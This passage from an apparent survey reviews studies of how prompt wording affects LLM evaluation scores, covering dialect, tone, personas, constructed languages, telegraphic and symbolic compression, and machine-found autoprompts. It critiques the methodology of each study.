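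Lacalamita's own experiments use tasks with no correct answers. In one, models rated 1,411 school and university scenarios, such as a teacher passing on a student's grades, on a scale from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). GPT-4o-mini rewrote each scenario in AAVE, Indian English and "Gen Z" slang, while simple programs removed grammatical words or added typing errors. For two models, the table gives the share of ratings that changed and the average change. It leaves out DeepSeek-7B, which failed to give a valid rating for 85% of the original scenarios.

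| Variant | GPT-4o-mini, changed | GPT-4o-mini, average shift | Llama 3.2, changed | Llama 3.2, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary "be" removed | 7% | +0.04 | 10% | −0.02 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 15% | −0.01 | 42% | −0.60 |
| Indian English | 31% | +0.23 | 40% | +0.35 |
| AAVE | 42% | −0.67 | 79% | −1.40 |
| Gen Z slang | 48% | −0.51 | 79% | −1.43 |

Lacalamita concludes that models become more cautious as the wording moves further from standard English. However, the rewrites sometimes change the scenario. One original asks whether classmates may share a struggling student's attendance record with the university librarian. The Gen Z version calls the librarian a "book guru" and replaces "share" with "spill the tea", which means to gossip. A person might also find gossiping less acceptable than sharing a record, so a model's lower rating isn't necessarily a bias against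 slang.

Comparing each rewrite with its own original doesn't isolate the effect of style if the rewrite describes a different act. This weakens Lacalamita's argument that the comparison rules out poor rewrites as an explanation for the large shifts. Lacalamita is more convincing in warning that GPT-4o-mini's versions may be caricatures, and in treating the dialect results as an upper bound on the effect of style rather than a claim about real speakers.

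The program-made variants avoid this problem, and their effects are mostly smaller. Some of the changed ratings may still be noise, because the thesis measures run-to-run variation only for its other task, film recommendations. In that task, grammar changes had no significant overall effect on the average rating of the recommended films, but typing errors raised it by 0.02 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.22 for Llama 3.2.

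### Politeness and rudeness

Yin, Wang and colleagues studied politeness and model performance across languages in *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024). Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, drew on that work when they rewrote 15 English questions by hand in nine styles, including polite and aggressive ones. The questions are about opinions, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness, so the answers can't be scored for accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered every version and then rated from 0 to 5 how closely each answer matched its answer to the original question.

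The polite versions averaged 3.50 and the aggressive ones 3.39. With so few questions, each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so the experiment found no difference between the two tones. It also does not show that either tone changed the answers much, because Sotic and Kamps do not report how similar two answers to the same wording would be. Answers to opinion questions tend to vary, so a repeat of the original question might also have scored about 3.5.

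They also looked closely at one question, which asked the model to rank six social values. The model gave a different order with no explanations when the prompt was aggressive, and discussed several possible priorities without giving a single ranking when it was polite. These are only two replies, but if the pattern held more widely, politeness could lower a benchmark score by making a model less likely to give one answer.

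Measuring a small effect of tone on accuracy takes many questions. Suppose a rude prompt changes the correctness of 10% of answers and lowers accuracy by 2 points. An evaluator would need about 1,000 questions, each asked in both tones, for the drop to be twice its standard error. With 50 questions, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, so small studies could easily reach opposite conclusions by chance.

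### Personas given to the model

A prompt can also assign a style to the model itself. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) used one sentence in the user message to tell GPT-5-mini that it was under the influence of a drug, and asked it 100 science questions from ARC-Challenge per condition. The system prompt stayed the same and required a last line with "Answer:" and a letter. A reply without a letter counted as wrong.

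| Persona | Correct | No letter found | Correct among replies with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Replies without a letter explain much of the drop, and Doudkin notes that the reasoning in some of them pointed to the right option. The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that these replies don't explain the whole drop. But the questions answered with a letter differ between personas, so these percentages don't cleanly measure ability either.

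The sober score of 45% suggests that something else was wrong. Mistral-7B, a much older and smaller model, reached 72% on ARC-Challenge in the tests by Biderman and colleagues. Doudkin limited each reply to 300 tokens and reports that many of the alcohol replies broke off mid-thought. Yet even under cannabis, which produced the longest replies, the median length was only 268 characters, far less than 300 tokens of English. The limit may also have covered the model's hidden reasoning, which would often have left too little room for an answer. In that case, a persona that made the model reason longer would score lower even if the reasoning were just as good. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether this is the cause.

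### Personas that guide the rewriting

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, used personas to vary the wording of the questions rather than the model's role. They combined 100 short character descriptions, such as a taxi driver switching to electric cars, with each of 12 attributes, such as "elderly" or "less than high school-educated". Two language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, then rewrote benchmark problems as each of the 1,200 resulting characters might have phrased them. The researchers told the models to keep all the information, add nothing, and refuse if they weren't confident. They didn't give the models a list of stylistic features because they wanted to avoid exaggerating any single trait.

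The problems came from the benchmarks CoQA (short answers about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice common sense) and DS-1000 (data science programming). To check that rewriting preserved the meaning, the researchers had a language model judge whether the rewritten text still entailed the correct answers, and dropped the questions that failed. They also reviewed 60 of the most extreme cases per benchmark by hand. As a control, the same models rewrote the problems in Standard American English, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of rewriting.

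Ten open-weight models did worse with most personas than with the standard version. Truong and colleagues report average differences of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on the three benchmarks between the best and worst quarters of personas, but these are probably relative changes. In their example, Qwen-3-32B fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000. The second drop is a third of the score but only six points.

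The model rankings shifted only slightly. The paper also reports rank changes of between −19 and +14 places on the DS-1000 leaderboard, but these come from a simulation that changes one model's score and keeps the others fixed. In the experiment, the models tended to struggle with the same personas. The correlation between models was 0.84 on CoQA and 0.44 on DS-1000, but only 0.07 on CosmosQA. When a style lowers most scores together, the ranking changes less than in the simulation.

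Scoring may explain some of the models' agreement about which personas were difficult on CoQA. The researchers compared its free-text answers with reference answers by word overlap and by similarity of meaning. One of their printed rewrites changes "vegetables" to "veggies", and any model that repeats the new word could lose credit for a correct answer. CosmosQA has fixed options, so its scores don't depend on wording in this way, and the models hardly agreed on which personas were difficult. But CosmosQA scores also varied less, which could also explain the low agreement.

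The entailment check has limits too. The same rewrite drops the chicken from a list of foods, which matters only if a question asks about it. It is less clear what entailment means for a programming problem, where the correct answer is a program and not a fact in the text. A rewrite could also keep the answer but make it harder to find, for example by adding "maybe" and "I guess" around it, and the worst-performing personas did use more such hedging words. Truong and colleagues call the measured losses a lower bound because the check removed texts that lacked the answer, but this doesn't follow if the remaining rewrites made answers harder to find.

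Fourteen personas were among the worst quarter for at least six models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them were "less than high school-educated" and four were "elderly". This is evidence about how Gemma and Qwen portray such people's writing. The researchers don't claim that real older or less educated users would get worse answers.

### Germanic and Latinate vocabulary

English often has two words for the same thing, one inherited from Old English and one borrowed from French or Latin, such as "begin" and "commence". In *The Etymology Tax*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Orbis tested whether this choice affects reasoning, using 250 murder mysteries of about 1,000 words each from the MuSR benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 replaced words with Germanic or Latinate alternatives without changing the sentence structure, and eight models were asked to name the murderer in each version.

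Average accuracy was 64.2% on the original stories. It fell by 2.5 points with Germanic vocabulary (p = 0.019) and by 3.7 with Latinate vocabulary (p = 0.003). Orbis had expected Latinate words to help, since they are common in academic writing, and concludes instead that any departure from the usual mix of English words lowers accuracy, and that Latinate words lower it more. The claim that Latinate words are worse is doubtful, because in another pair of versions, which allowed DeepSeek to rephrase whole sentences, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the Germanic stories and only 2.5 on the Latinate ones.

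The p-values also apply only to these particular rewrites. The eight models are the observations, so the p-values indicate that other models would probably do worse on these rewrites too. But all eight models read the same 250 texts, so a few stories damaged in rewriting would lower all their scores together. If a lost clue turned a story that every model solves into a guess between two suspects, damage to 13 stories would produce the Germanic drop, and damage to 19 would produce the Latinate one.

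To avoid losing clues, Orbis required the rewrites to keep the same names, numbers and sentence count, and to stay within 7% of the original length. These rules followed a pilot in which "kittens" became "felines". But the paper reports no check that a reader could still identify the murderer. Its printed examples contain small shifts in meaning, such as "deadly secrets" becoming "deathly hidden truths". The Latinate example contains "betwixt", which comes from Old English, so the rewriting seems to have made the text more ornate as well as more Latinate.

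DeepSeek also produced a version that kept the original vocabulary and only made pronouns and times clearer. Accuracy barely changed (+0.5 points), so rewriting by this model doesn't always lower scores, although this version probably changed fewer words. Orbis generated three more rewrites for each of 80 stories with especially large effects. Of the 40 stories whose scores had dropped most, 33 showed a consistent effect across the rewrites. A single unlucky choice of words can't explain that, but the same model wrote all the versions and could have made the same clue less clear each time.

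Having another model translate the text back into everyday English could show whether the clues survived. If accuracy recovered, the vocabulary would be the likely cause of the drop.

### Real speakers and imitations

Model-written variants could exaggerate the effect of a dialect through caricature, but they could also understate it. Lin and colleagues tried artificial changes to the text, including inserting typical AAVE features into standard sentences, and these lowered scores less than the versions written by AAVE speakers did. The researchers attribute the difference to conversational habits that grammar rules miss.

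De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, compared models with real speakers. They asked GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the latter with and without reasoning, to write the next turn in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. All of them used fewer features of the dialect than the speakers had. Gemini with reasoning used the fewest and produced the least varied text, even though it was the best at recognising the features in other people's speech. A model that can identify a dialect therefore can't necessarily write it. Although these models drifted toward standard English when continuing a conversation, a model told to write slang may use far too much of it, as GPT-4o-mini did with its "book guru".

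Using a language model to check the variants can hide such problems. Sotic and Kamps had GPT-4.1 rate whether their rewrites kept the original intent, and it gave the aggressive versions a perfect average of 5.00. But GPT-4.1 was also the model under test, so if it misreads a phrase when answering, it may make the same mistake when checking. Lacalamita inspected a random sample by hand and found the scenarios intact, but checked for the right people and conditions, which a rewrite can keep while using a phrase like "spill the tea".

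A stronger check could have speakers of the dialect solve the problems, with one group given the original wording and another the rewritten wording. If both groups solved equally many, the rewriting would not have made the problems harder for them, and a drop in a model's score would reflect how the model handles the dialect. If the second group solved fewer, the evaluator would have to subtract that difference from the model's drop before attributing the rest to the model.

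## Constructed languages and compressed registers

Speakers of a dialect can check whether a prompt reworded in it sounds right. Very few people can do this for Klingon, and strings of symbols have no native speakers. Researchers who use such wordings need to check separately whether models understand them and whether they still contain everything the task requires.

### What models know of constructed languages

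*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and 21 constructed languages. Sixteen of the languages, including Esperanto and Interlingua, take their vocabulary from natural languages. In Interlingua, "This country is small" is "Iste pais es parve", whose meaning a reader of Spanish or Latin could guess. The other five, including Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, have invented vocabularies.

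The translation scores use chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. Copying the English sentence unchanged earns some points, especially if the target language borrows English words. The table shows how far the average scores exceed this copying baseline.

| Models | Vocabulary | From English | Into English |
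|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight models | Invented | −1.8 | 4.5 |
| Ten open-weight models | Borrowed | 5.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Invented | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Borrowed | 22.6 | 33.8 |

When the open models wrote in a language with an invented vocabulary, they did worse than if they had copied the English. For "A woman is reading", GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the correct Klingon, while OLMo-2-7B wrote the Klingon for "Hello" and Qwen3.5-27B repeated one syllable. The two proprietary models could also read invented vocabularies almost as well as borrowed ones. Whether a model can interpret a Klingon prompt therefore depends heavily on the model.

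Most models translate out of these languages better than into them. Toki Pona, which has only about 130 words, is an exception. The two proprietary models averaged 52.1 when translating into it and 34.5 when translating out of it. The small vocabulary makes Toki Pona easy to write, but each word covers many meanings, so the text is ambiguous.

Jeong and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages, using pairs of matching sentences.

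| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |

The training used about a million tokens per language, a tiny amount compared with a model's original training data. Klingon and Quenya scores barely moved for the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. The poor starting scores therefore reflect a lack of exposure more than an inability to handle invented words. However, the test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, which for several languages include translations of the video game Minecraft. The trained model might do much worse on different text, such as a Klingon instruction to put its answer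 on the last line.

### What a low score under such a prompt could mean

A lower score with a Klingon system prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to understand Klingon. Suppose a model scores 60% with no system prompt and 80% when an English system prompt tells it to reason step by step. With the same instruction in Klingon, it scores 66%. The model may have followed the instruction on 30% of the questions and failed to understand it on the rest, since 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66. Or it may have understood the instruction every time and lost 14 points for another reason, such as writing part of its reply in Klingon so that the extractor missed the answer.

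A glossary could help separate these explanations. When Jeong and colleagues added dictionary entries to the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B's scores for translating into English rose by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. If a glossary also restored the score under a Klingon system prompt, unfamiliar vocabulary would be the likely cause of the drop. The evaluator could also ask the model to restate the instruction in English, as suggested earlier for Latin.

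Without such checks, a striking result is easy to overinterpret. In an informal test, a security engineer asked 12 models whether to take a stable corporate job or join a chaotic startup. In English, most declined to choose. All seven models that replied coherently in Klingon chose the startup, while seven of the nine that replied coherently in Lojban chose the corporate job. The engineer argued that the models had absorbed a culture of honour from Klingon fan writing and a concern with evidence from Lojban.

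But the prompts also differed in content. The Klingon version included a reference to not losing one's standing, and the Lojban version required the model to choose rather than leave the decision to the user. A fair test would also include English prompts with the same content. Each model answered only once per language, so the results are anecdotal.

### Removing words from the question

Compressed English avoids the vocabulary problem because the remaining words are familiar. Some users recommend a "caveman" style without grammar words to save tokens, which providers charge for. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) defined five levels of reduction and tested the approach on eight models, with 11,465 questions from five benchmarks. The table roughly applies these levels to the print shop question from the first section.

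| Level | What stays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | A print shop packs 25 boxes of 60 cards each and sells 250 cards. How many cards are left? |
| Telegraphic | Everything except articles, prepositions, conjunctions, modal verbs and similar words | print shop packs 25 boxes 60 cards sells 250 cards. How many cards are left? |
| Keywords | Nouns, verbs and numbers | print shop packs 25 boxes 60 cards sells 250 cards cards are left |
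| Nouns | Nouns and numbers | print shop 25 boxes 60 cards 250 cards cards |
| 15 tokens | The first 15 words of the noun version | (unchanged, because only nine words are left) |

In one condition, a program removed words from the question, and the system prompt stayed the same. In the other, the question stayed whole, and the system prompt told the model to answer in the reduced style. The system prompts were in ordinary English, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the system prompt itself is compressed.

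The results for GPT-4o show the contrast between the two conditions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage.

| Level | GSM8K, words removed from question | GSM8K, clipped answer | BoolQ, words removed from question | BoolQ, clipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.8% | 91.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Telegraphic | 74.4% | 95.6% | 74.1% | 87.8% |
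| Keywords | 22.1% | 93.4% | 35.7% | 87.2% |
| Nouns | 5.8% | 88.9% | 5.7% | 89.1% |
| 15 tokens | 0.4% | 57.5% | 0.0% | 90.8% |

Removing words from the question lowered accuracy even at the telegraphic level, and most other models showed the same pattern. But the lowest scores must reflect more than comprehension. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50% on BoolQ, so a score of 5.7% means that most replies contained no answer the extractor could recognise. A model given only a list of nouns may reasonably respond by asking for the question.

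The 15-token figures are even less informative. Adeyemi and colleagues also shortened the maximum reply at each level, from 400 tokens for full questions to 20 at the last level, in both conditions. Replies to the shortest questions averaged 19.8 tokens across the models, so the limit cut off nearly all of these replies.

Removing words from the question usually didn't save money either. At the telegraphic level, Claude Haiku 4.5 read about 16 fewer tokens per question but wrote 10 more. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for this model, so a million questions would save about $16 on reading and add about $50 for writing. On average over the five benchmarks, the cost rose by 3% for Haiku, 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% for the model the paper calls GPT-5.4, and fell by 3% for GPT-4o. (The paper's list of model versions gives an identifier for GPT-5 from August 2025 as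 the GPT-5.4 version.)

### A large effect of the system prompt on scoring

The two conditions have different system prompts even with no compression. The prompt for shortened questions is only a request to answer accurately and completely. The prompt for full answers also requires step-by-step reasoning and a last line that begins with "Answer:". On the full GSM8K problems, Haiku scored 22.4% with the first prompt and 95.1% with the second. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Sonnet scored 1.0% with the first and 88.2% with the second.

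Sonnet scored low on CommonsenseQA under the plain prompt because the extractor found an answer in only 3.7% of its replies, not because its common sense was worse. A similar problem probably explains most of Haiku's gap, though some of its replies may also have reached the 400-token limit. These differences are among the largest in the study, and they come from two system prompts in ordinary English.

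They also undermine one of the paper's comparisons. Adeyemi and colleagues measure a model's robustness by dividing its accuracy with telegraphic answers by its accuracy with telegraphic questions. The ratio ranges from 1.5 to 3.7 and is 2.71 for Sonnet. But the published accuracies give Sonnet a ratio of 2.07 even when no words are removed, which means much of the apparent robustness comes from the format instruction. Comparisons within a single condition are more trustworthy because the format instruction, or its absence, stays the same.

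### Asking for clipped answers

Clipped answers lowered scores only slightly on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. Sonnet scored between 98% and 99% on ARC-Easy's science questions at every level of compression. On arithmetic, scores fell mainly at the last level, where the system prompt asks for little more than the answer. At that level, Sonnet's score on GSM8K fell to 38.5%, from 97.1% with full answers, and Haiku's fell to 12.7%, from 95.1%. Both models scored over 95% with telegraphic answers, so they evidently need to write out their working but don't need to use grammatical sentences.

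Haiku scored 96.9% on ARC-Easy with full answers, 48.9% when it could use only nouns and numbers, and 95.2% when it gave little more than a letter. It could clearly answer most of the questions, so either the ban on verbs disrupted its reasoning or its replies became harder to parse.

Models that reason before they answer had a different problem, the limit on reply length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's hidden reasoning counted towards this limit, which became stricter at each level, and its accuracy fell steeply. Kimi K2.6 used the whole limit and returned no visible text for 99–100% of the questions with clipped answers, so the researchers excluded it. A length limit can ruin a test in this way, so these failures do not show that the models reason badly in telegraphic English.

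### Correct answers with different text

Adeyemi and colleagues also compared each clipped answer with the same model's full answer. A second language model judged whether everything in each answer followed from the other. At the telegraphic level, 51.9% of all outputs from six models were correct but failed this test. The paper calls these models non-reasoning, although one of them, GPT-5.4, does hidden reasoning.

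Much of the 51.9% probably reflects omitted detail rather than changed meaning. For example, one BoolQ question asks whether a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's full answer was yes, with a description of the ride from the passage. Its telegraphic answer was just "Yes", which doesn't imply anything about the description, so the pair failed. When the test was only whether the text supported the correct answer, the share of correct outputs that failed dropped to 11.4%.

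The paper argues that length doesn't explain the result, because the rate rose to 80.4% when the full answers were cut to the length of the clipped ones. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, this truncation raised the rate from 18.3% to 92.0%. But cutting a step-by-step solution short usually removes its conclusion, so the two texts would match less often whatever the clipped answer contained. A better control would compare two full answers written under differently worded system prompts, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks this baseline.

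The paper describes the result as a difference in surface text, not in the claims made. This difference doesn't affect the score on a benchmark that checks only the final letter, but it does matter when a person reads the explanation or an LLM judge gives credit for it.

### Clipped answers and answer extraction

A clipped style can also make a model look better than it is. Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 points on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, when instructed in the system prompt to answer telegraphically, with accuracy rising from 36.5% to 71.9%. The share of replies in which the extractor found an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%.

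Dividing accuracy by the share of readable replies gives a rough estimate of how often Gemma was right when its reply was readable, about 74% with full answers and 82% with telegraphic ones. If that rate had stayed at 74%, better extraction alone would have raised the score to about 65%, accounting for roughly 29 of the 35 points gained. The remaining points may not reflect a real improvement either, because the readable replies in the two styles came from different sets of questions. Full answers may have been readable much less often because long ones reached the token limit before the last line.

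Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain from compression only if the extractor found an answer in at least 95% of the full-style replies. The rule is sensible, and 45 of the 80 combinations of model, benchmark and condition fail it. But extraction failures can create losses as well as gains, so the accuracy drops under shortened questions need the same scrutiny. Earlier examples in the dispute over scoring mostly concerned unusual prompts that made correct answers harder to find, but Gemma's case shows that the baseline score can also be faulty.

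### Deleting and recoding information

A compressed register can shorten a text by deleting information or by recoding it, that is, expressing the same information in another form. A register deletes information that a task needs if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same text. Without its verbs, the print shop question reads the same whether the shop sells 250 cards or buys them. Nobody could answer it reliably, so a wrong answer doesn't measure how well a model reads clipped English.

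The telegraphic filter can also change meaning. "The price rose to 20 dollars" and "The price rose by 20 dollars" both become "price rose 20 dollars". People who write telegraphically would normally notice the problem and keep the "by". At the keyword level, the filter also removes "not", which reverses some questions. An unknown part of the accuracy loss in *CAVEWOMAN* comes from questions that the filter made unanswerable.

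Using a trained program to choose which words to delete doesn't solve the problem. LLMLingua-2 uses a small model to predict which tokens matter least. When Adeyemi and colleagues used it to cut questions to half their length, three models scored only 20–35% on GSM8K. They scored 6–7% on ARC-Easy because the program had deleted the letters that label the options. LLMLingua-2's developers designed it for long documents and worked examples, which have more words to spare than a short question.

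### Rewriting text in symbols

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried recoding instead in *Telegraph English*. Their register puts one fact on each line, mostly in capitals, and replaces common phrases with about 40 symbols, such as an arrow for causation and "∴" for "therefore". A language model rewrites a text by following a 430-line specification. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote 4,081 passages of up to 1,000 words, and other models then answered multiple-choice questions about them. One set covered key facts, and a smaller set covered fine details, with wrong options such as 4.3% where the passage had 4.8%.

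| Questions | Model | Original text | Telegraph English | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts | GPT-4.1 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Key facts | GPT-4o-mini | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Key facts | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Fine details | GPT-4o | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.933 |
| Fine details | GPT-4o-mini | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.820 |

The models could read the symbols without training on this register. The losses were small on key facts but reached 9.5 points for GPT-4o-mini on fine details. GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions, which may be why it answered all of them correctly from the original text.

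The comparison with deletion is less convincing. Telegraph English kept 58.5% of the tokens on average and LLMLingua-2 kept 50%, although the paper describes the two methods as matched at about 50% compression. The extra text could explain some or all of Telegraph English's advantage, which on key facts is only a tenth of a point for two of the three models.

Recoding can also delete information. In one legal passage, a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice became "DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE", which omits "calendar", the detail needed to answer a question about whether the days were calendar or business days. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this loss to the symbol vocabulary rather than to the model that did the rewriting. The paper's opening example has a similar flaw. In the original sentence, false positives fell by approximately 12% compared with traditional methods. The rewritten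 line keeps the 12% but drops "approximately" and the comparison, even though the specification puts fidelity ahead of brevity.

### Shorthand written for other models

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress texts as densely as they could while keeping them readable for another model, without requiring that humans could read them. The result, which the paper calls BabelTele, mixes words from several languages with abbreviations, emojis and logical symbols.

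In a test with ten passages and 30 questions, university students did worse with the shorthand than with the original text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The shorthand also had high perplexity for language models. For Llama-3-8B, it was 177, compared with 10 for the original passages and 11 for ordinary summaries. High perplexity therefore doesn't always mean that a model can't use a text. Part of the increase is expected, because perplexity is measured per token and the shorthand packs much of the same content into fewer tokens.

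The researchers then had six models read each other's shorthand and answer 214 questions about long stories and articles. The table shows the accuracy for four of the readers and three of the writers.

| Reader | Original text | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by Gemini | Written by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemini | 97.2% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 77.1% |
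| Kimi | 93.0% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 68.7% |

These results help to show whether a model's shorthand omits facts or only obscures them. Every reader should do worse if a fact is missing, but some should still find it if it is only obscured. All six readers lost between 18 and 25 points on Kimi's shorthand, and Kimi itself lost 24, so Kimi had probably left out much of the information needed to answer the questions. Readers lost between half a point and 4 points on GPT-5.4's shorthand. GPT-5.4 also compressed least in a separate test on longer documents, removing about 75% of the text, compared with over 95% for Gemini.

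Scores also depend on which model reads the text, but model size doesn't explain the differences. Five Qwen models lost between 10.75 and 14.95 points on Gemini's shorthand, and the drop didn't shrink steadily as the models got larger. Dense text can also make models reason for longer. DeepSeek used an average of 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original text and 2,493 with Kimi's shorthand. The extra reasoning alone could lower scores on a benchmark with a tight output limit.

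It is unclear how much BabelTele's strange style helps beyond making the text shorter. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Zhu and colleagues compared BabelTele shorthand with ordinary summaries that used about the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 64.8% with the full conversations, 62.5% with shorthand and 61.1% with summaries. A developer could therefore use readable English summaries instead, which people could check for mistakes, and lose about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

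All three compression studies shortened questions, answers, documents or messages, but none shortened the system prompt. The back-translation check described earlier would show whether compressing a system prompt into caveman or symbolic form had deleted part of the instructions. In that check, a second model would expand the compressed prompt into plain English without seeing the original.

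## Prompts written or found by machines

Language models wrote many of the rewordings in the experiments above, mostly as substitutes for human writers. Developers also use models and search programs to find prompts that raise a score, and some of these prompts look nothing like instructions for the task.

A machine can produce a prompt in three ways. A model can draft one, such as a system prompt for a customer service assistant. The draft is usually fluent, but nobody has tested it against other wordings. A search program can try many fluent drafts and keep the one that scores highest. A program can also assemble a prompt token by token without requiring it to make sense, which usually produces an unreadable autoprompt.

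An evaluator can treat the score of a machine-drafted prompt as an ordinary measurement, but the score of a prompt found by search is partly luck, because the search selected that prompt for scoring well.

### How a prompt search works

A typical search for a fluent prompt has six steps:

1. A language model or a person writes a set of candidate prompts.
2. A program discards candidates that break the rules, for example by being too long.
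3. The target model answers practice questions under each remaining candidate, and the program calculates the accuracy.
4. The program keeps the best few candidates, and a language model writes variations of them.
5. The program repeats the third and fourth steps for several rounds.
6. The finalists compete on a second set of questions, and the winner then answers a third set, the test set, which played no part in the search.

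This kind of search needs only the target model's outputs, but a search for an autoprompt usually also needs the model's internal numbers. It starts from arbitrary tokens and a desired output, and calculates how changing each token would affect the probability of that output. It then tries a few hundred promising replacements, keeps the best one, whether or not the resulting prompt is grammatical or meaningful, and repeats.

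### Unreadable prompts that work

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared autoprompts with ordinary prompts on fact-completion tasks. In one task, the model had to name the continent a place belongs to. OPT-1.3b, a small model from Meta, did better when the place's name was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than by "belongs to the continent of".

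Across all tasks, OPT-1.3b averaged 46.1% with autoprompts and 28.8% with prompts written by people. Like the shorthand that models wrote for each other, the autoprompts worked despite high perplexity, about 30,000 compared with 400 for the human prompts. But the autoprompts had an advantage, because the search fitted them to as many as 1,000 example facts per task, while the human prompts had no such tuning. Some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common, and the word "Antarctica" could have helped in this way.

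Kervadec and colleagues also measured which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. They suggest that the models had developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. Unusual tokens would probably activate some different units anyway, so low overlap is weak evidence of a separate pathway. Both models were also very small by current standards.

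Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable equivalents of ordinary requests. They took a request p\*, collected 100 replies to it, and searched for another prompt p that would make the same replies as probable as possible. The distance between the two prompts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p\*, p) = E[log P(reply | p\*) − log P(reply | p)],

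where E is the average over replies to the original request. It is zero if both prompts make every reply equally probable.

One request was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 read the 100 replies and guessed that the prompt had been "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3 from the original. The search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a distance of 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, the result was closer to the original than the guess was for about 92% of 100 requests.

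However, the distance depends on the exact wording of the replies, not their quality. A reply to a question may begin differently from a reply to a command, even if both contain the same information. GPT-4's guess could therefore be a good paraphrase despite its larger distance.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues found 100 of them using Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 rate whether other models' replies answered the original requests. Gemini Pro's replies received the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Readable fragments such as "aerate soil", which could also help a person guess what to do, probably explain part of this success.

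### What the tokens in an autoprompt do

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni returned to the subject in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which examines autoprompts one token at a time. Its main experiment used 208 ten-token autoprompts. Each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same short continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did.

The researchers first deleted tokens from the autoprompts as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the autoprompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. Some unnecessary tokens are unsurprising, because the search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would have been enough.

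The last token could almost never be removed. It often led naturally into the continuation, as when an autoprompt ended in "they" and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues."

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one replacement that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others were keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a predictable way. In one autoprompt, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changed a continuation about the colour of a mushroom into one about the colour of a face.

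This qualifies an earlier finding by Melamed and colleagues that autoprompts depended on nearly all of their tokens. They had replaced tokens with a single placeholder, which can disrupt the prompt even where many ordinary tokens would work equally well.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. On average, they could delete 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. So autoprompts and ordinary text may have more in common than their appearance suggests. The two can still activate different internal units, because a model can respond similarly to deletions in both without processing them identically.

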